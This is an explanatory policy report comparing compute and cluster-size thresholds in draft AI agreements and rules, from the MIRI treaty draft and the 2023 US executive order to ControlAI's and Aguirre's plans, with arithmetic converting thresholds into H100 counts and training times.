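# Cluster-size thresholds in draft international AI agreements

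## Clusters, accelerators and the units in which thresholds are set

Training an AI model is a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well on a large body of data. For the most capable models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months. In 2024 and 2025, researchers and campaign groups drafted several international agreements to slow or stop the development of more capable AI. Some of these drafts would require anyone who owns more than a set quantity of chips to register them with an authority and accept monitoring. The quantity varies widely between drafts, and the strictest sets the threshold at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fit in two servers.

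An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor, such as the H100 or Google's TPU, built for the arithmetic of AI, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Many accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), and gaming computers still use closely related chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for verifying limits on AI training, distinguished accelerators from gaming chips by how fast they can pass data to one another. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 is fast on its own, but its links to other cards are slow, so a large training run on such cards wastes much of their speed.

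The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. It therefore uses the combined speed of a set of chips, and counts any chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI.

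A cluster is a set of accelerators that can share one computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the word for any amount of hardware that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. In practice most clusters sit in one data centre, because communication over distance is slower. A treaty needs a definition that inspectors can check. Under the MIRI draft, chips form a cluster if they meet any one of three tests: they are in the same place, the data links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or the owner has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip servers in one building make a cluster of 24 chips under the first test. The second test excludes ordinary home computers, because 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centres. These details matter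 about as much as the size threshold itself, which would have little effect if an owner could turn one large cluster into ten small ones by unplugging a few cables before an inspection.

### Why drafters count hardware

AI development needs skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the United States government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Two users cannot, however, use the same chip capacity at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can deny everyone else access to it. Large numbers of chips also need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can notice.

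Chips are expensive too, at roughly $30,000 per H100 in 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, and very few firms can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government that wants to know where new chips go therefore has only a few companies to ask.

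Hardware is not a good measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy for capability. One known fault of this proxy is that better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, which is why the MIRI draft restricts some research as well as hardware. Another is that a finished model is hard to control, because its weights (the trained parameters) can be copied as easily as any other file and running it takes far less hardware than training it. This is a reason to act at the training stage, while the hardware requirement is still large.

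The case for regulating hardware also depends on scale. When Sastry and colleagues call computing power detectable, they mean thousands of chips in a large data centre, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from regulation as one safeguard. A draft with a very low threshold still benefits from the small number of chip manufacturers, but it loses much of the detectability that made hardware attractive to regulate.

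### Total computation and speed

Drafters set two kinds of limit, in units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Drafters measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

A training threshold is an amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which an authority monitors, licenses or bans a training run. A declaration threshold is a cluster speed or size above which the owner must register. The training threshold is closer to the concern behind these agreements, because a model's capability tends to rise with the total computation used to train it. A cluster's speed is weak evidence of its use, since the owner may be training a new model, running an old one for customers, or doing something unrelated to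 AI.

The case for limiting clusters anyway starts from what an inspector can observe. Shavit notes that training a harmless model and training a dangerous one can take the same hardware and differ only in code and data. To tell them apart, an inspector needs access to the machines or their records, and so must first know where the machines are. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough between rivals, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Shavit's own scheme also depends on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an owner's chips for traces of forbidden training. Because this would prove nothing about chips the owner never listed, governments would also track every chip from the factory onward.

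*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, distinguishes two ways of cheating. In the first, a developer declares a training run but understates its compute. The regulator can then estimate the compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the model. For most language models, the model-based estimate is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The two estimates normally agree to within a factor of two, and a tenfold gap would be evidence of a false report. In the second, the developer declares nothing, so the regulator has no figures to compare. In that case, according to the study, regulators could use a map of large clusters and their owners, built from compulsory disclosure, records of chip sales, satellite images and energy use.

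A cluster limit can also discourage forbidden training runs without anyone being caught. If every undeclared cluster is small, a forbidden run on one of them takes so long that few would attempt it. The calculation below shows how long.

### Declaring, monitoring and prohibiting

Crossing a threshold can trigger three different duties. The lightest is declaration, which requires the owner to tell an authority that the cluster exists. Under the MIRI draft, each country would submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days.

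Monitoring goes further, because the authority tracks what the chips are doing. Licensing, which is closely related, requires the developer to get permission first. The MIRI draft requires both for medium-sized training runs. The developer must hand over code and data in advance, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing before it starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a milder arrangement in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power check for that notice before granting access. The board adds that such a system could develop into a licensing regime.

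The third duty is prohibition, with no option to seek permission. The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above a certain total amount of compute, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. It does not cap the number of chips anyone may own. A company may keep a hundred thousand accelerators if they are in a declared facility and inspectors can monitor them. The draft's cluster threshold limits the size of a cluster that may stay undeclared and unmonitored, so "a ban on more than 16 chips" would be a poor description of it. Another draft may attach a different duty to its threshold, so comparing the two requires knowing what each obliges an owner to do.

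### The H100-equivalent

Accelerators vary in speed, so counting chips would give an old, slow one the same weight as a new, fast one. The usual solution is to measure capacity in H100s. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as the capacity of a single H100 in its SXM (server) version, 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

Precision is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Halving it typically doubles the speed, so the same H100 manages about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. The MIRI text therefore uses a second measure, Total Processing Performance, which multiplies speed in trillions of FLOP/s by bit length. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score, whichever format its manufacturer advertises. The definition also excludes the extra speed some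 chips gain by skipping zeros.

Dividing a threshold in FLOP/s by the speed of one H100, which is about 10^15 FLOP/s for most purposes, converts it to H100-equivalents. A cluster of 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s is then about 5,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure refers to 8-bit speed, the divisor is 2 × 10^15 and the result is about 2,500, so a draft that doesn't state the precision leaves its threshold uncertain by a factor of two. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips that fit under a fixed threshold falls with each new generation.

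The unit compares only speed. Memory also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less, and their draft sets a separate limit for it.

Training thresholds don't count lower-precision operations at a reduced rate either. The MIRI draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) count all operations equally, whatever their precision. This seems the right choice if the aim is to track capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained at 32-bit precision does only marginally better than one trained at 16-bit precision with the same number of operations. Developers therefore lose little by training at lower precision, and a rule that counted those operations at a reduced rate would reward them for a change they already have reason to make.

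### From chips to training time

One formula connects the two kinds of limit:

**training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)**

The European Commission gives developers the same relation, solved for total FLOP, as one way to work out whether a model falls under the AI Act. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%.

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a real computation achieves. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips are idle part of the time while they wait for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish.

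A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation would take 234 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the total above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The cluster's real speed is 1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the run would last about 20 million seconds. It would take 117 days with 8-bit numbers, or 585 days at 16-bit precision and 20% utilisation. With 100 chips at the original settings, it would take more than six years.

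The formula fits known cases reasonably well. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, this would take 68 days, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for most leading training runs.

A drafter can also work backwards from a training limit to the largest cluster that may safely go undeclared, but must then decide how long a violator would be willing to wait. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, finishing 10^25 FLOP within four months takes about 1,950 H100s. Over a full year, which Erben and colleagues think training runs are unlikely ever to exceed, about 640 are enough, or 320 with 8-bit numbers. That expectation is based on companies in open competition, which can lose business if they train slowly. Someone training in secret under a worldwide ban would have less reason to hurry,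 so a cautious drafter might assume more than a year.

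## The United States reporting rule of 2023 and its cluster threshold

The United States was the first government to put a cluster size in an official reporting requirement. The requirement was part of Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, so the threshold no longer applies, but it was the obvious precedent for anyone drafting a treaty in 2024 or 2025.

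Section 4.2(b) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set three conditions for a cluster, all of which had to be met. The machines had to be in a single data centre. They had to be "transitively" connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, so two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links joined them. The cluster also needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

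Any company, organisation or individual that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. The rule did not require permission to own a cluster or monitoring of its use.

Developers had to report more, and their threshold was based on the training run. A company that trained or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find dangerous behaviour). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

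The order also applied the cluster threshold to foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring those companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Until Commerce set its own definition, a training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the test above. A foreign customer who trained for longer on a somewhat smaller cluster would have fallen outside the definition.

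A cluster had to meet all three parts of the test, so an owner could escape it by failing one. Two neighbouring data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have counted as two clusters, no matter how fast the cable between them was, and neither would have reached the threshold at 16-bit speed. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because a cluster has to meet only one of its three tests.

### The threshold in chips

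At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100s. The order did not state a precision, so an owner could also have read it as 8-bit speed, which gives about 50,500. It also did not exclude sparsity, the speed gained by skipping zeros. Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity is twice as high again, and on that reading about 25,000 H100s would have met the threshold, a quarter of the 16-bit count.

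The threshold was very high for its time on any of these readings. The 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest publicly documented training runs of 2024, had a combined 16-bit speed of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a sixth of the threshold. At 8-bit speed they reached a third of it. At $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s would have cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion, excluding the building. The threshold probably covered very few clusters, and perhaps none, when Biden signed the order.

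### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The figures in the order were to apply only until Commerce defined its own technical conditions, which it was to update regularly. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have set a quarterly schedule and a procedure for the required reports.

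The proposal kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but changed what counted as a cluster. It raised the networking speed required from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. The two buildings in the example above would count as one cluster if a fast enough link joined them. The proposal also excluded sparsity, which removed the lowest of the three readings. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. It still did not state a precision, so the threshold could mean either 50,000 or 100,000 H100s.

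Owners would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter of any cluster above the threshold that they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for instance, would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS could have learned of a large cluster before anyone switched it on. It would then have sent questions, and the owner would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. An owner with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

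The draft regulation was mostly about models, though. All the topics it listed for those questions concerned the training, ownership, testing and safety of models. The explanatory text repeated the order's requirement to state a cluster's location and computing power, but the list did not include it. BIS could still have asked for this information, since the list was open-ended.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The zero suggests that the bureau was not certain the rule would apply to anyone yet. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined. If there were 15 of them, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which is a trivial burden for a company that can afford a cluster of this size.

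### How officials justified the number

The order sets the threshold at 10^20 without explaining why, and the proposed rule cites the order for the figure without adding a reason. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it said the government wanted the information to check that AI systems were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse. These are reasons to have a reporting rule, but they would apply equally well to a threshold ten times higher or lower.

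The training threshold may explain the cluster threshold. A cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 50% utilisation it would take 23 days. The drafters may have wanted to know about any cluster that could produce a reportable model within a month. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the two round numbers may have been chosen independently.

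The threshold was much too high to catch every cluster capable of a reportable run. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, about 6,400 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in a year, and about 19,500 could do it in four months. This gap did little harm under the order, because developers had to report the training run whatever the size of the cluster. It would matter much more in an agreement that used cluster reports to find developers who did not report their runs.

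Most of the public argument was about the training threshold. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, used the same 10^26 line in a bill that the governor later vetoed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes his defence that the line excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and later proposed a ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s on cluster size in a plan of his own, called computation the best available measure "by general consensus". Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research nonprofit, saw "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk. The two kinds of threshold are easily confused. The article gives 10^26 as a number of operations per second, a speed that would take a cluster of about 100 billion H100s.

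Hooker's objection applies more strongly to the cluster threshold, because a cluster's speed is weak evidence of what its owner is training. Wiener's defence is weaker here, because the owner of a smaller cluster could still train a model above Wiener's threshold by taking longer.

The best argument for the number is that it was high enough for the rule to affect almost no one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on training thresholds, argues that regulators should use them to select a few models for closer scrutiny, without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $100 million and thought that very few American companies had spent that much on one. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected the European Union's lower threshold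 of 10^25 to cover more companies than its regulators anticipated.

A threshold meant to spare small firms tends to rise over time. BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology advanced, and noted that updates to the technical conditions might limit the growth. A regulator who wants to prevent a dangerous model would instead have to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The law journal article cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match an earlier model with a sixteenth of the computation, so a threshold of 10^20 would have to fall to about 6 × 10^18, or some 6,300 H100s at 16-bit speed.

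### Revocation and the law in 2026

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with dozens of other Biden-era orders. *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*, a note by the law firm Quarles, attributes the decision to competition with China and to complaints from some in the technology industry that the order's obligations could stifle American innovation.

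The proposed rule had not taken effect when the order was revoked. It rested partly on the order and partly on the Defense Production Act, which the revocation left untouched, so Commerce did not have to abandon it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the department's regulatory agenda still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025. The listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, because agencies often carry old entries forward. Neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal seems to have followed, so the rule's formal status is unclear, but as a proposal it is not binding.

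As of late 2026, no federal law appears to require the owner of a cluster to report it because of its computing speed. The closest measures use other criteria. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to some models before release. Which models it covers doesn't depend on the size of the developer's cluster. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision with the help of classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

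An export rule of November 2026 does apply to data centres, but based on whom they serve. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. An American company that built a huge cluster at home for its own use would not need a licence under that requirement.

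A bill in Congress would come nearer to a size threshold, though one set in electrical power. The proposal by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 50 megawatts would run some 36,000 of them, whose combined 16-bit speed is about a third of the 2023 threshold. The bill is meant to measure the data centres' effect on the environment, but it would also give the government a list of large AI sites.

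### Owners who answer to the regulator

The rule of 2023 and 2024 could be light because the owners were subject to American law. The Defense Production Act allows the President to subpoena records, inspect premises and property, and take testimony under oath, according to the Federal Register notice. A company that hid a billion-dollar cluster would have been defying a government with power over its staff, buildings and bank accounts. Commerce therefore did not need to search for clusters. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large models, and its proposed rule relied on owners to send an email every three months.

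A treaty between the United States and China could not rely on this. American officials cannot subpoena a company in Shanghai, and if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it might own the hidden cluster itself. Chinese officials would face the same problems in the United States. Each side would need some way to check the other's declarations, which is why the MIRI draft adds inspectors and Shavit's scheme tracks chips from the factory.

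Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain under a treaty. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and promised to protect it from disclosure, but a treaty might give a rival government the location and size of each large cluster. The owner and its government would both have reason to object.

An unreported cluster would also have mattered less under the American rule than under a treaty. BIS wanted the information partly to help the government decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models for the defence industry, which is close to the opposite of what the treaty drafters want. If an owner failed to report, officials would have had a less complete picture of the industry. Under a ban on dangerous training runs, somebody might be using the unreported cluster for such a run. Treaty drafters therefore have a reason to set the threshold below the smallest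 cluster that could do serious harm, even if that means registering far more than 15 owners.

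## The ControlAI plan and its 10^17 FLOP/s licence

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two AI policy researchers, published a draft treaty for a global compute cap, a worldwide limit on the computation anyone may use to build an AI system. The treaty would make countries report where their AI chips are, but it sets no cluster-size threshold. Miotti later led the writing of *A Narrow Path*, the plan of the campaign group ControlAI, which would require owners to get a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s.

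The 2023 treaty sets two limits on total computation. Countries would ban AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. For systems between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty defines "advanced hardware" as any powerful chip that can be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold.

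That covers many chips. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, a single H100 would pass 10^21 FLOP in 23 days. The H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own draft, so a home computer might reach that total in two to eight months. The chip in that computer is therefore also advanced hardware, unless the word "powerful" excludes it.

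Countries would have to report only "large concentrations" of such chips, but the treaty doesn't define "large". One country could list its sites with more than 10,000 chips, another its sites with more than 100, and both could claim to have complied. The Moratorium Threshold suggests that clusters of about 64 H100s should count, since one could complete 10^24 FLOP in a year at the same settings. A register that left them out could miss a banned training run.

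The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers mostly train large models at lower precision. It has no rule for converting lower-precision operations into 32-bit ones, so a developer could argue that a 16-bit training run contained hardly any FLOP. Miotti and Wasil offered the text as a template and left much of the detail to later negotiations, including the powers of inspectors and the design of an enforcement agency.

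### Three licences and two ceilings

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 and revised it in April 2025. The plan has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second adds international institutions so that rivalry between countries doesn't undo those measures. The third is to develop AI that people can control.

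Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. They list four numerical limits for ControlAI's plan:

| Limit | What it triggers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence | About 100 H100s |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition | About 10,000 H100s |
| 10^25 FLOP | Licence | A quarter of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B |
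| 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition | 26 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B |

ControlAI's short brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, gives the same figures for the two licences. It mentions neither ceiling, perhaps because the ceilings belong to the plan's international phase.

The 10^17 FLOP/s threshold in the brief is for a compute licence, which a national regulator would issue to "cloud service providers and data centres". Licensees would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks to find out who is renting their chips. The brief doesn't list what licensees must report or how often, so it is less specific about reporting than the American proposal of 2024.

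The brief also doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to the provider or the data centre. Suppose a cloud company has 20 small sites with 50 H100s each. At 16-bit precision, no site reaches 10^17 FLOP/s but the company has ten times that much, so it would need a licence only if the threshold applies to the provider. The brief doesn't specify a precision either. If the figure refers to 8-bit speed, about 50 H100s are enough to reach it.

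A developer would need a separate training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with the commitments that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The plans would include procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. A third licence, with no computation threshold, would cover applications built on a licensed model. The regulator would approve an application automatically unless it made the model significantly more capable.

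The compute licence would apply to far smaller owners than the American rule did. Its threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is a thousandth of the 10^20 operations per second in Biden's order. The chips for a cluster at the licence threshold would cost about $3 million, which a university or medium-sized company might well spend. The plan would also ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the American figure. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster about 60% over that limit.

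Some owners would never apply for a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's methods for finding them as satellites, aircraft and monitoring of electricity use, which suit large sites. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment outside, so these methods would probably miss a cluster at the plan's own licence threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking chips from the factory still works when the threshold is low, but they don't find it among the plan's measures. The plan does include a registry of chip locations, but a registry that depends on owners coming forward would miss these owners too.

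### Does the reason produce the number?

ControlAI's one stated reason for licensing clusters as well as training runs is to stop the misuse of large-scale computing power for unregulated AI development. A training licence works only if developers apply for one. The compute licence also puts a duty on the owner of the machines, who can see that a customer has rented thousands of chips for three months and can ask what they are for.

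This supports licensing clusters above some size, but it would support a threshold of 10^16 or 10^18 FLOP/s just as well. The brief gives no calculation that leads to 10^17.

A cluster of 10^17 FLOP/s running at full theoretical speed would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to complete 10^25 FLOP, and a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s would take just as long to complete 10^27. At 50% utilisation, each would take more than six years. The ratios may match by design or just because the drafter picked round numbers, but they mean that an owner without a compute licence couldn't realistically carry out a training run that needs a training licence, which was not true of the American threshold.

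If this was the aim, 10^17 is stricter than necessary. The one-year assumption used earlier gave about 640 H100s, or 320 with 8-bit numbers, so ControlAI's figure is three to six times lower. That margin seems reasonable, but if better algorithms are equivalent to doubling computation every nine months, they would use up a threefold margin in about 15 months and a sixfold one in about two years. The margin before the plan's outright ban is much wider, since an unlicensed cluster would need over 600 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

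The ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s must have a different purpose, because the owners it restrains already hold licences. Most plausibly, it is meant to slow prohibited training. A licensed owner who broke the rules and trained past 10^27 FLOP would need six years at 50% utilisation, and the authorities would have most of that time to notice and step in. The ceiling would also slow permitted training moderately. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 110 days on the largest legal cluster, at 40% utilisation, instead of the 68 days calculated earlier for Meta's cluster.

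The delay the ceiling imposes depends on what counts as one cluster. An owner with ten sites, each just under the ceiling and joined by fast cables, could reach 10^27 FLOP in less than eight months if the sites worked together efficiently. A ceiling on each building would therefore need a rule about the links between buildings, such as the networking tests in the MIRI draft.

### From national regulators to an international body

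The plan starts with national law, which gives it an advantage over a treaty that has no effect until rivals agree. ControlAI proposes turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent regulators. Each would have a board, advised by a group of scientists, that could set the licensing thresholds and order a model to be shut down. Superintelligent systems, systems that can escape their intended environment and AI that improves other AI would be prohibited whatever their size, and the regulator could delete them and prosecute the people responsible. But it would have trouble finding prohibited work on a cluster too small to need a licence.

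ControlAI adapted the brief for particular countries. The British version keeps the same compute licence. In the American version, the President would nominate the regulator's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. ControlAI compares this structure to that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

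National regulators can't stop a company from training a model abroad, so the plan's second phase adds a treaty and international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD. This expansion raises a problem that ControlAI's American and British briefs can avoid, because the plan calls for regulators who are independent of politicians and China's political system leaves little room for them. Local officials in China also tend to see data centres as a source of growth and prestige, and a licence that starts at 100 H100s would require their help at many small sites. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model. Its regulators answer to the government, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check China's declarations under a treaty. A similar arrangement for chips would rely more on outside verification than on the regulator's independence.

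The thresholds must also come down as algorithms improve. The 2023 treaty calls for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and its proposed agency could adjust both limits. The later brief leaves this to each national regulator's board. Neither text has a formula or schedule for reductions, so each one would need a fresh decision, and owners just below the licensing threshold would have a reason to fight it. National boards might also set different thresholds, and companies could then move their chips to the country with the highest one.

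The reductions would have to be steep. If 10^17 FLOP/s was the right figure in April 2025, when ControlAI revised the plan, and the nine-month doubling has continued, the equivalent threshold in December 2026 would be about 22 H100s, not far above the 16 in MIRI's draft. On these assumptions, much of the gap between the two proposals comes from when the number was chosen and whether anyone has updated it.

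### Prohibiting superintelligence instead of data centres

By 2026, some opponents of AI development in the United States wanted to ban the construction of new data centres. ControlAI opposed this. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue on the group's behalf that a domestic ban would weaken the country without preventing superintelligence. Companies could build abroad, or spend the money on better algorithms and use the data centres they already have. Leahy and Alfour oppose deregulation just as strongly, and want an international prohibition on superintelligence itself.

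The ControlAI plan distinguishes superintelligence from its "precursors", the tools and resources needed to build it, including computing power. It argues that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system nobody can control threatens its owner too. Precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses, so a country that gave them up alone would lose out to its rivals. The plan therefore proposes that countries regulate and monitor precursors through agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined. This condition is stricter than that of the 2023 treaty, which would have entered into force after two ratifications, even if neither country had any large clusters.

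This argument doesn't rule out the compute licence, since an owner who accepts oversight can keep a cluster of any size below the ceiling. The ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s is consistent with Leahy and Alfour's position only as part of an international agreement. If the United States imposed it alone, American companies would have to break up or switch off their largest clusters while Chinese companies kept theirs, the kind of unilateral sacrifice that Leahy and Alfour reject.

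A prohibition on superintelligence would still need a hardware threshold, because inspectors would have to decide which clusters to watch. Leahy and Alfour propose "strict mutual verification" and suggest export controls against countries that build data centres "above a certain level", but don't specify the level.

Leahy and Alfour's point about algorithms makes it harder to choose a threshold. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that the language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, while an equivalent costs $73 today, a nearly 600-fold fall in about seven years. Some of the fall comes from cheaper and faster chips, so it overstates the progress in algorithms, but both trends let people with small clusters do what once required large ones. Leahy and Alfour use the example to show that existing data centres could still become more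 dangerous under a ban on new ones. So could clusters below any fixed licensing threshold, including the one ControlAI proposes.

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* moves in the same direction. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and commit the country to seeking an international agreement. The earlier brief centred the regulator's powers on a licensing system with fixed computation thresholds. ControlAI now puts the ban on superintelligence first and treats hardware limits as one means of achieving it. This makes the political case easier to explain but leaves the choice of a cluster size to whoever writes the detailed rules.

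## The Aguirre plan and its 10^18 FLOP/s verification line

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute endorses ControlAI's plan but thinks it would take more political will than his own. His alternative, set out in the March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, relies on the chips themselves for much of the enforcement. Tightly linked clusters of at least 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) could keep computing only while a remote controller kept renewing their permission.

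In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes hard caps on computation to prevent superintelligence. He also wants to stop AGI, meaning AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He relies mainly on legal liability and licensing to do so, because a cap would have to be quite low to rule out AGI. Developers who used no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow could avoid the strictest liability.

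### A cap on training and a cap on speed

Aguirre sets the training cap at 10^27 FLOP. He caps total computation because regulators can measure and verify it, though it is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk. His only reason for choosing 10^27 is that no model trained by early 2025 had used that much, and he accepts that a higher or lower cap might prove better.

The cap would therefore have stopped nobody at first, but it may be starting to matter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that the training computation of leading models doubles about every six months. If that rate has held since Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, training computation will reach 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2026.

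The other cap limits an AI system's speed to 10^20 FLOP/s. This matches the American reporting threshold of 2023, but it applies to a system of connected models rather than a building full of chips. An owner could have a million H100s as long as no single AI system used more than about 100,000 of them at once.

Aguirre wants a speed limit because a faster system can do more. At minimum, he pictures superintelligence as a large number of AI systems, each much more capable than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed. He doesn't explain why the limit should be 10^20 FLOP/s. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), used much lower figures of 10^25 FLOP for training (roughly what GPT-4 took) and 10^16 FLOP/s for running. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a human.

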